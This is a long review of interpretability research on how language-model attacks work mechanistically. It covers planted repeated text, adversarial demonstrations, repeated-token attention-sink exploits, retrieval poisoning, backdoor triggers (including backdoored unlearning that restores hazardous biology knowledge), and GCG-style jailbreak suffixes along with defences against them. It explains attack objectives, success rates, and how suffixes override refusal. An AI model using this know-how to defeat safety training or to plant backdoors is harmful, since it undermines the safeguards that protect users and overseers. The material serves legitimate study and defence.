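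Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same phase. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers consider their evidence causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of models, likewise links the ablation result to an attention-only model.

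Language models also copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of longer words and copy them whole. With the token heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A defence that only switched off token-level copying might therefore still let a model copy the meaning of a malicious passage.

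An obvious way to exploit the induction circuit is to plant repeated text. Suppose a document gives the payee's account number once, after a certain phrase, and an attacker adds nine lines that each repeat the phrase followed by the attacker's number. When the model writes the phrase in its answer, ten earlier tokens match the induction head's query. If all ten have the same attention logit, the attacker's number gets 90% of the attention they share. The nine contributions add up because they all promote the same token.

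A real model may not closely follow this prediction from the circuit. An induction head can match several recent tokens as well as the current one, so the number on the genuine line could get a higher logit if the text around it resembles the answer more closely. Other heads may also raise its logit.

Planted examples could work in a similar way if induction heads match meanings as well as exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that they do. If the pair A*, B* appeared earlier in the text, the head may respond to a token A that is similar to A* by promoting a token B that is similar to B*. A prompt with several harmful questions, each followed by a compliant answer, would then set up a pattern that the model could continue by answering the next harmful question.

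In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) tested prompts of this kind, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. Four harmful examples raised the success rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct from 42.6% to 97.5%, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the rate was 2.2% without examples and 1.5% with them. Both models can presumably continue a pattern, so that ability alone does not determine whether the attack works. The heads involved cannot be identified from these success rates.

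*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It examined LLaMA-2-7B-Chat under a jailbreak that exploits the model's tendency to continue text. Ablating certain heads, which the paper calls continuation heads, lowered the attack success rate on three datasets. The name is based on this result, which does not show that the heads perform induction, so it is still unclear whether jailbreaks depend on induction heads in particular.

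### Adversarial demonstrations

Developers often put demonstrations in a prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", to show the model how to label a new one. In Zhou and colleagues' main attack, which is subtler than planting harmful examples, the attacker publishes a model along with demonstrations that the user never sees. With white-box access, the attacker searches for a few tokens to append to each demonstration so that the model gives every new review the attacker's chosen label.

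The demonstrations keep their correct labels, so a model that simply continued their pattern would still answer correctly. The attacker wanted the models to answer "positive". The table gives the percentage of negative reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset, that each model labelled correctly without and with the attack.

| Model | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
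| OPT-6.7B | 87.8 → 0.0 | 93.8 → 2.0 | 93.0 → 0.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.2 → 42.2 | 81.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 0.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 76.4 → 37.8 | 88.0 → 13.4 | 90.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 → 73.4 | 91.6 → 8.2 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model easier to hijack. However, each demonstration adds its own suffix, so the number of attack tokens also rises. The trend reversed in one of their tests, where LLaMA-7B sorted news articles by topic and the attacker wanted it to answer "tech" every time. Under attack, the model still labelled 20% of sports articles correctly with four demonstrations and 56% with eight.

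When the same method added suffixes to four harmful examples, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1.5% to 62.0%.

To explain how the suffixes work, Zhou and colleagues compared attention maps for one SST-2 prompt in LLaMA-7B. In the attacked version, two suffix tokens received the largest weights when the model produced the label. They call this a "possible mechanism", and the maps can't support a much stronger claim because they cover only one prompt in one model and omit the tokens' value vectors. Random tokens in the same places would be a useful comparison, since they might attract similar weights without changing the label. A stronger test would apply attention knockout between the suffixes and the position where the model produces the label, across many prompts.

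Results from their defence, which adds a few clean demonstrations to the attacked prompt, give another reason for caution. On SST-2 with four attacked demonstrations, LLaMA-13B's accuracy on negative reviews rose from 13.4% to 68.4% when the clean demonstrations came first, but was 13.2% when they came last. Zhou and colleagues explain this with another pair of maps, in which the model attends mainly to the front of the demonstrations.

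The order had the opposite effect for jailbreaks. With clean demonstrations at the front, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 66.4%, slightly higher than without a defence. Putting them at the end cut it to 9.3%, and also worked better than the front on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The tasks and some of the models differ, so this does not refute the explanation for film reviews, but a general preference for the front of the prompt can't explain both results.

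### Attention sinks and repeated tokens

Attention sinks are tokens that absorb a head's unneeded attention weight, such as the separator token in BERT. In language models with a causal mask, the sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) credit Xiao and colleagues with showing that these sinks matter for fluent text. They also cite later work that compares a sink to a bias term, a fixed quantity in a calculation.

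A model first has to identify the first token. LLaMA-2-7B has no absolute position signal for this, and Yona and colleagues worked out how it manages without one:

1. In the first attention layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so tokens mostly attend to other tokens. The causal mask leaves the first token nothing to attend to except itself. It therefore receives only its own value, which distinguishes it from every later token.
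2. In an early feed-forward layer, one or two neurons respond to this difference and add very large numbers to the first token's vector. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that the feed-forward network computes. Heads in later layers then attend strongly to the token with the enlarged vector.

The method fails when one token repeats many times. The repeated tokens all have the same value vector in the first layer, because the model's position encoding changes only queries and keys. Attention at a late copy averages mostly over vectors identical to that copy's own, so the output is close to what it would be if the copy were the first token.

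The earlier softmax arithmetic helps explain why this takes so many copies. Suppose 20 ordinary tokens come before the repeats, and each has a logit 3 higher than the repeated token's because these heads favour other tokens. The ordinary tokens together still get 80% of the attention after 100 repeats, but only 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. Yona and colleagues proved that, for the whole model, the vector of the last copy converges to the vector of the same token on its own as the number of repeats grows.

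The neurons that create the sink then respond to the repeats, and later heads give the repeated tokens unusually large weights. In the team's tests, this took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Setting the neurons' output to zero sharply shrank the enlarged vectors at both the first token and the repeats in all four models, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons produce both.

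It is less certain that enlarged vectors cause the harmful behaviour. Yona and colleagues built a patch that holds a sink neuron at its ordinary, inactive value at every position except the first. In examples from LLaMA-1, the original model stopped repeating a word and drifted into unrelated prose, while the patched model kept repeating it. These examples support the explanation but don't show how often the patch works. The patch had small side effects on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2-7B's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's fell by between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five.

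The fault matters for security because earlier researchers had used repeated tokens to make ChatGPT output text it had memorised in training. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how a disturbed sink leads to such leaks. Their example from Pythia-12B, a model with public training data, is weak evidence. After 50 repeats, the model produced a passage about 3D printing that resembled a web page in the training data, but the passage paraphrased common knowledge and was not a verbatim copy. Fifty repeats is also far fewer than it took to trigger the sink neurons in the other models.

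A filter that blocks long runs of one token would not remove the fault. In LLaMA-2-7B, different first-layer heads detect the first token for different groups of tokens. Tokens from the same group can therefore trigger the sink without exact repetition, and Yona and colleagues found pairs that did so. They did not measure how often the method leads to harmful output. Some tokens in LLaMA-2-7B did not create a sink when repeated. The first-layer behaviour was also specific to that model, so the details of the attack may not apply to other models.

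### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head copies requested information from a long input into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests. They hid a short answer inside a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it. Each time the model wrote a token of the hidden answer, they credited a head with copying that token if the head attended most to the same token inside the hidden answer.

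A head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copied in this way. The team averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head, while 45–73% scored zero. Fine-tuning hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. The scores of base models and their later versions had a correlation above 0.8.

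Masking experiments show that the heads matter for retrieval. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle-in-a-haystack score fell below 50. Switching off random heads did much less damage. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, masking retrieval heads also lowered performance on questions about recent news articles but hardly changed answers that relied on knowledge from training.

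*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score credits only exact copying, so it can overlook heads that find a relevant passage and help the model paraphrase it. An attack could therefore work through heads that the score misses.

Two kinds of error that occurred without an attacker in Wu and colleagues' tests suggest what an attacker might try to cause. In some failures, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model extracted irrelevant information. In others, they attended mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink, and the model invented an answer. Someone who writes a document could aim for the first error by making a false passage resemble the answer to a likely question, so that the heads work normally but copy from the wrong source.

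There is little direct evidence that malicious text exploits retrieval heads. The closest measurements come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to the model. *When Context Bites* (2026) studied attacks that add poisoned documents to such a collection. Attention spread over the relevant documents in ordinary answers but converged on the poisoned documents in poisoned answers. The contrast was clearest when the study added up the attention weights for each document and divided by the document's length, so that long documents did not score higher for their length alone.

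That shows a change in attention, which could be useful for detection, but it does not show that retrieval heads carried the false answer into the output. Switching off the retrieval heads would not isolate their role in the attack, because the model would lose genuine information too. A better experiment would block only their attention to the poisoned document and compare the result with the same block on an equal number of other heads. If the false answer disappeared only when the retrieval heads were blocked, they probably carried it.

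### Backdoor triggers

An attacker who can influence training can give a model a backdoor instead of relying on the heads it already has. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the attacker activates with a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

Some backdoors in BERT are clearly visible in its attention weights. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared average attention weights in clean and backdoored models. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens received far more attention than other tokens, especially from a small set of heads, while clean models gave them no special weight. This difference appeared only on inputs that contained the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't find it by looking at attention on ordinary text. The averages also don't show whether these heads cause the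 wrong output or merely respond to the trigger.

In language models, an attacker can combine a trigger with the attention sink. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. The attacker performs the unlearning and releases a model that passes the usual tests but recovers the knowledge when the trigger is present.

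One demonstration of the attack used ICLM-7B and text from books. The original model scored 99.7 on a test of word-for-word recall. After backdoored unlearning, it scored 0.02 without the trigger and 90.7 with it. The attack also worked on Zephyr-7B, which had unlearned hazardous biology. Its accuracy on biology questions was 31.6% without the trigger and 58.1% with it, compared with about 66% for the original model.

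A trigger worked better near the start of the prompt than in the middle or at the end. Shang and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, because the first few tokens already attract a large share of attention. In the backdoored model, attention to a trigger at the start was markedly higher than in the original model, while a trigger in the middle had a much weaker effect.

Attracting attention to the trigger is not enough, because an ordinary sink contributes little. Shang and colleagues therefore also trained the attack to control the values of the early tokens, adding a training term for the lengths of the value vectors at the first eight positions. The term keeps these lengths close to those of a properly unlearned model when the trigger is absent and close to those of the original model when it is present. When only 5% of the training examples for unlearning contained the trigger,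 the backdoor remained effective with this term but no longer fully restored the knowledge without it.

To test whether attention sinks cause the recovery, Shang and colleagues set all attention to the first eight tokens to zero in every head and layer. Word-for-word recall with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.14, and a score for answering questions about the books fell from 55.5 to 40.8. They conclude that attention sinks are a key mechanism behind the recovery.

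However, the trigger starts right after the first token, so the experiment blocked most or all of the trigger along with the sink. Even a backdoor unrelated to sinks would probably fail if the model could not attend to its trigger. Blocking attention to the first token alone would be more informative, because it would disturb the sink but leave the trigger accessible. Shang and colleagues also found that trigger position made little difference in standard backdoor attacks, so any special role for the sink may be limited to unlearning.

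Experiments on backdoors that switch a model's output language test individual heads more directly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) studies the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were backdoored during pre-training. It uses activation patching to rank the heads that process the trigger and the heads that normally encode the output language. The top ten heads of each kind had between three and six in common, giving a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43.

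That overlap is far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of ten heads in a model with 1,000 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse heads that already help select the output language. A defender who removed the shared heads would risk damaging the model's normal control over that language.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a backdoor in a model with 8 billion parameters. Three Latin words (nine tokens) switch the model's output from English to French. Heads in the early layers gather information from these tokens at the last position of the sequence. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, and the feed-forward network in the final layer converts it into higher logits for French tokens. Corrupting the vector at the last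 position in any layer stopped the backdoor but also impaired the model's normal abilities.

In the middle layers, the signal travels in a direction orthogonal to the one the model normally uses to represent language, so a probe for the usual language signal would not detect it. This seems to conflict with Lasnier and colleagues' conclusion that backdoors take over a model's existing language representations as well as its components. Part of the conflict may be only apparent, since a head can write different information in different directions, and the same heads could therefore handle both signals. The route Kulumba and colleagues found also means that a defender may see attention to the trigger only in the early layers, because the model can produce French without attending to the trigger once the information has reached the last position.

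## Optimised suffixes that dominate the end of the prompt

An attacker who can only write prompts can't plant a backdoor, which requires influencing training, but can search for tokens that make the finished model misbehave. The best-studied attack of this kind appends a suffix, usually a short string that looks like gibberish, to a harmful request. Experiments on Gemma2-2B-it trace the effect of such suffixes to the last few tokens of the prompt, where the model computes the start of its answer.

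### Searching for a suffix

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work with a method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The attack does not aim for one particular harmful text, because a model could word its answer in many ways. It aims for a reply that opens by agreeing and restating the request, since a model that has begun like this will usually carry on with the harmful content. The search minimises a loss that is low when the target opening is likely:

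L = −log p(target opening | request, suffix)

The target restates the request because a suffix that only made an agreeable first word likely could do so by changing the subject, for instance to a request for a joke.

Text can't be changed in tiny steps, so GCG uses white-box access to estimate which single-token replacements in the suffix would lower the loss. It tests a sample of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats.

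Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests. With a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 99 against Vicuna-7B and 56 against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then searched for a single suffix for 25 requests together and tested it on 100 other requests. It succeeded on 98% against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

On Llama-2, one shared suffix worked much better on unfamiliar requests than tailored suffixes did on the requests they were made for. This may be because a search on one request can settle on a suffix that makes the model produce the target opening and then refuse, which is less likely when the suffix has to work on 25 requests. Even so, a search on one request sometimes finds a suffix that works on many. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that the best of 50 suffixes made on Llama-2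 worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. The effectiveness of these suffixes apparently depends little on the wording of the request.

Some suffixes also worked on closed models from 2023 that the search had never accessed. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on four open-weight models and tried it on 388 requests. It succeeded on 47.4% of them with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4, 36.1% with PaLM-2 and 1.8% with Claude 2, compared with 8% or less on each model without a suffix. When they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the rates rose to 86.6%, 46.9%, 66.0% and 2.1%. They suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Suffixes transferred less well when the search ran too long, which suggests that they became too specific to the open-weight models.

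### Adding attention to the objective

GCG's objective covers only the model's output. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) measured how attention changed during the search, using the average last-layer attention weight from the tokens of the target reply to those of the suffix in Llama-2-Chat-7B. As the search went on, this average and the attack success rate rose, while attention to the system prompt and the request tended to fall.

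That correlation alone is weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow during a search will be correlated. Wang and colleagues also changed the objective in their method, AttnGCG, which keeps GCG's loss and adds a term that rewards attention to the suffix. The table shows the percentage of 100 AdvBench requests on which each method succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | GCG | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|
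| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 48 | 58 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 47 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42 | 45 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 73 | 81 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 63 | 75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 94 | 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 83 | 89 |
| Average | 64.3 | 70.6 |

Several of the differences are only a few requests, so a single row is weak evidence. But AttnGCG did better on all seven models, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each method were equally likely to come out ahead. The gain was larger for suffixes shared across requests. After a search on 25 requests, the average success rate on 100 new requests was 80.3% with GCG and 91.7% with AttnGCG.

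Wang and colleagues argue that the jailbreaks succeed mainly because attention shifts away from the request. Their figures only partly support this. The average attention score of the request's tokens fell from 0.058 at the start of the search to 0.046 with GCG and 0.042 with AttnGCG, so GCG, which doesn't reward the shift, produced about three quarters of the drop that AttnGCG did. They also found that AutoDAN, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts, lowered the score much further, to 0.012, but succeeded on only 35% of requests against Llama-2-Chat-7B.

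Their explanation is that a model may agree to help and then write something irrelevant if it attends too little to the request. This explains some of the gap. When any response without standard refusal phrases counted as a success, AutoDAN reached 56% and overtook GCG, at 51%. AttnGCG was still ahead of both at 60%, even though it left the request with more than three times as much attention as AutoDAN did. Prompt length may also matter, because a long prompt dilutes attention to the request even if none of its tokens attracts unusual attention.

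The extra term could also have helped for a reason unrelated to hijacking, for example by keeping the search from getting stuck. A version that rewarded attention to some other part of the prompt would be a useful comparison.

Later attacks also manipulate attention. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) report in *Attention Eclipse* that their method raised GCG's success rate on Llama2-7B-chat from 67.9% to 91.2% and needed less than a third of the time. The 67.9% baseline is well above the 48% found by Wang and colleagues and the 56% found by Zou and colleagues, although all three teams attacked the same model with requests from AdvBench. The teams judged success differently, among other things, so comparing attacks within a study is safer than comparing them between studies. The attack in *May I have your Attention?* (2025) targets defences against prompt injection and directs attention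 to the injected instruction instead of a meaningless suffix.

The suffixes transferred very poorly to newer closed models. Wang and colleagues found success rates of 0.5% for GCG and 1% for AttnGCG on Gemini-1.5-Flash. An attacker would normally need white-box access to the target.

### How a suffix affects the start of the answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B-it and tested them on 741 harmful instructions, which gives almost 890,000 possible pairs. With so many outcomes, they could ask why some suffixes work, others fail, and a few work on a large share of the instructions.

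In a knockout experiment, cutting the path from the suffix to the final template tokens stopped nearly all of the attacks that had worked. A patching experiment changed what attention added at the same tokens, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

Part of each result follows from the architecture. Because of the causal mask, the template tokens are the only ones that a suffix can affect before the answer starts, and the model computes the first token of the answer at the last of them. If no template token can attend to the suffix, the model will begin its reply almost as if the suffix were absent. Conversely, patching in the attention output of every layer at all the template tokens from a successful run recreates that run's vectors there, so the reply must begin with the same probabilities as in that run.

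The architecture lets later tokens of the answer attend to the suffix directly. The knockout left this path open, but the attacks still failed, whereas blocking the suffix's other paths rarely stopped an attack. This is good evidence that the suffix has most of its effect before the answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow. The finding also fits GCG's objective, which scores only the opening of a reply.

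### The dominance score

The knockout removes all of the suffix's influence on the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how large that influence normally is with their dominance score, which applies Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition to groups of tokens.

Take one template token i in one layer, and let T be a group of tokens, such as the suffix. The group's contribution is

C_T = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕᵢⱼ fₕ(xⱼ)

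where h runs over the layer's heads and j over the tokens in T, αₕᵢⱼ is the attention weight in head h, and fₕ(xⱼ) is token j's transformed vector in that head. Adding up the contributions of all groups gives Y, the layer's whole attention output at token i. The dominance score uses the dot product of C_T and Y, which counts only the part of the contribution that points in the same direction as the total. Written as a share, it is

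D_T = (C_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

The shares of all groups add up to 100%. A group whose contribution opposes the total has a negative share, so another group's share can exceed 100%.

In an example with invented numbers, Y is (4, 0):

| Source | Contribution | Dot product with Y | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 12 | 75% |
| Request | (1, −2) | 4 | 25% |
| Everything else | (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |

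The request's vector is about 70% as long as the suffix's, but most of it is perpendicular to the sum of all the contributions, and the other contributions cancel that part. The request therefore adds only a third as much to the sum as the suffix does.

In Gemma2-2B-it, GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens more than 1.5 times as strongly as other types of suffix did. The contribution of the harmful instruction fell, starting in the early layers. This is consistent with attention hijacking, although other contributions fall partly because one source supplies a larger share of the total.

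A large share does not explain why a suffix works, since a long poem at the end of a prompt might also dominate the template tokens without making the model more willing to help with a crime. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers a possible explanation. It found that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, which alter the residual stream along the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing. These changes build up over the layers and weaken the signal to refuse.

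Unlike the separator token in BERT, these sinks affect the output. Amplifying the influence of the suffix's sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%. Both figures are relative, so a rise of 276% would take a success rate of 10% to 37.6%, and a cut of 84% would take 60% to 9.6%. Because the study changed the sinks' influence directly, its results are better evidence of cause than an observed difference in attention would be.

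Attention also has to carry a signal that the network computes from the suffix. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* examined GCG attacks on four safety classifiers from the BERT family and found that they work in two stages. Feed-forward layers near the bottom of the network first build the adversarial signal at the suffix's positions. The suffix's keys then attract attention from other positions, which spreads the signal. Suffixes from independent searches activated the same small set of feed-forward neurons.

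The second stage cannot work in quite the same way in Gemma. BERT has no causal mask, so a suffix can change the vectors of the request before it. In Gemma, a suffix can change only the vectors of the template and the answer, which come after it. The first stage could occur in either kind of model. If it does, a defence that monitors only attention would miss where the harmful signal originates.

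### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the universality of each of their 1,200 suffixes as the share of the 741 instructions on which it succeeded. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B-it, the Spearman correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

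A correlation of this size across 1,200 suffixes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only moderate. Its square is 0.30, so a suffix's rank in dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in its rank in universality. Many dominant suffixes must therefore work on few instructions, and some less dominant ones must work on many.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than the knockout. The knockout closed one path and left the prompt and the model the same, so that path must be responsible for the difference. The suffixes in the correlation contain different tokens, so they differ in many ways at once. Suppose that certain tokens weaken refusal and also have keys that attract attention. Suffixes with more of these tokens would be both more universal and more dominant, even if dominance had no effect on universality.

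A direct way to test this is to increase hijacking and measure universality again. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's objective that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. This term targets the path identified by the knockout more precisely than AttnGCG does, because AttnGCG rewards attention from the tokens of the target reply. It required no extra computation. Average universality rose from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2.

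These increases make it more likely that hijacking contributes to universality, since the researchers changed the objective themselves. The increases don't prove it, because the new term also leads the search to different tokens, which may have other effects. The averages also remain low. Even with the reward for hijacking, a typical suffix for Llama 3.1 failed on about nine out of ten instructions. But an attacker who can make and test many suffixes needs only the best one, and a higher average may reduce the number of attempts needed to find it.

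### Damping the strongest contributions

If jailbreaks depend on a few very strong contributions at the template tokens, weakening those contributions should stop many of the attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a method called Hijacking Suppression. It scales down the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens that have the highest attention scores. The method requires no further training and can be applied without detecting whether the message contains a suffix or where it is.

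For example, if a model has 26 layers of eight heads each, and the prompt contains a 50-token message and five template tokens, the message makes 26 × 8 × 50 × 5 = 52,000 contributions to the template. The method would shrink 520 of them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues applied the method to three models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Attack success fell from about 60% to 9.3% on one model, 16.3% on another and 23.7% on the third. Damping also applies to harmless messages, so it could have made the models worse at ordinary tasks, but utility fell by about 2 points or less.

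The result also supports the account of hijacking. The knockout cut every connection between the suffix and the template tokens. The damping weakened only the strongest 1% of connections from the whole message and still stopped most attacks, so much of a suffix's effect must pass through a small number of strong connections.

So far, the method is less convincing as a defence. At a success rate of 23.7%, roughly one attack in four still succeeds. More importantly, the tests did not include attacks adapted to the damping. An attacker who knows the model's weights and computation can run GCG against it with the damping switched on. This search might find suffixes that spread their influence over many moderate contributions, so that shrinking the top 1% would remove only a small part of it. Such suffixes may be hard to find or may not exist if the attack really needs a few strong contributions,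 but only a test with adapted attacks can settle this.

### Prefixes, larger models and other attacks

The same kind of attack can work without visibly hijacking attention in the later layers. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) used GCG to optimise tokens placed before the request as well as after it, and measured attention from the target reply's tokens in every layer of a Llama model. Successful suffixes received more attention in the later layers, in line with the earlier studies. With successful prefixes, the request received more attention than the attacker's tokens in most layers, and the prefixes received more only in the earlier ones.

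The causal mask suggests an explanation. A suffix comes too late to change the vectors of the request, so it has to compete with the request for the attention of later tokens. But every token of the request can attend to a prefix. By the later layers, the request's tokens may already carry the attacker's content, and a model that attends to them would pick it up. If this explanation is right, blocking attention from the request to the prefix should usually make the jailbreak fail, even though the answer's tokens could still attend to the prefix directly.

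This matters for Hijacking Suppression, which acts on the path from the user's message to the template tokens. A prefix could alter the request's vectors without using that path, and its influence might then reach the template through contributions too small to be in the top 1%. *Beyond Suffixes* measured attention weights, not dominance, so its results do not rule out prefixes dominating the output in some other way.

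It is also uncertain how well the findings carry over to larger models. Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained their most detailed results on Gemma2-2B-it, which is far smaller than the systems companies deploy. Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 among the models evaluated but gives no separate result for it. Larger models have more layers and heads, and the 1% of contributions that matter most in a small model may not account for the same share of an attack's effect in a large one.

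GCG suffixes are also unusual among jailbreaks because the search does not reward readable text, so it can choose strange tokens that produce extreme contributions. Attackers who use role-play, persuasion or long stretches of innocent text have less freedom to do this, and the damping results do not show whether their prompts depend on the same few contributions.

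## Attention heads involved in refusal

A jailbreak suffix has most of its effect at the template tokens, just before the model starts its answer. If the information that a request is harmful reaches those tokens through only a few attention heads, an attacker needs to disrupt only those heads. Disrupting a few should not be enough if many heads carry that information.

Three studies of such "safety heads" seem to conflict. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled a single head in Llama-2-7b-chat, and the model then complied with most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ablated 50 selected heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it then answered harmful requests. Srivastava and Panda ablated up to 20 heads in each of three models with almost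 no effect, but misdirecting attention often broke refusal in two of the models. Each team selected its heads differently, which may explain much of the conflict.

### One direction, many heads

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the residual stream. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared its vectors at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For a given layer and token, they computed

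r = average vector for harmful instructions − average vector for harmless instructions

They kept the one r that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. To erase this direction from a vector x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Erasing the refusal direction at every layer and token made all 13 chat models in the study, which have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same method to extract refusal directions from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

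Many heads can contribute to a single direction. The amount of r̂ at a token is the sum of what all the heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. Erasing the direction removes all these contributions, while ablating a head removes only that head's. If 40 heads contributed equally and nothing else did, ablating one would remove 2.5% of the signal.

In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. An adversarial suffix greatly reduced these contributions and shifted the heads' attention from the instruction to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length did not have these effects. The experiment covers only one suffix in one model, and it does not show whether refusal depends on these heads, because the team did not ablate them.

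Refusal may involve more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work that found families of directions able to control refusal, as well as a separate direction for harmfulness. A model may therefore comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

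### Ships and the single head in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues score a head by how much ablating it changes the model's response to a harmful query q. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the probabilities of the next token with and without the head:

Ships(q, head) = D_KL( p_original ‖ p_ablated )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The team argues that an aligned model nearly always refuses in a similar way, so any change from its usual probabilities suggests a shift towards compliance.

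A high Ships score doesn't always mean that ablating a head stops the model from refusing. Suppose a model starts its refusals with "I" 95% of the time and with "Sorry" 5% of the time. If ablating a head makes each word 50% likely, Ships is 0.49, even though the model still refuses. The score would be the same if the second word were "Sure" instead of "Sorry". The paper therefore also had the ablated models write full answers.

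Researchers have disabled heads in two ways. The first multiplies a head's query or key matrix by a tiny number, which brings all its attention logits close to zero. Each token then attends nearly equally to itself and every earlier token, so the head still produces an output but no longer selects among tokens. The second multiplies the value matrix by a tiny number. The head's attention stays the same but its output nearly vanishes, much as in ordinary ablation.

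With the first method, disabling the highest-scoring head for each query raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% on Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% on Vicuna-7b-v1.5. These tests used a simple question-and-answer template and no system prompt. With Llama-2's official template and system prompt, the success rate rose from zero to more than 30%.

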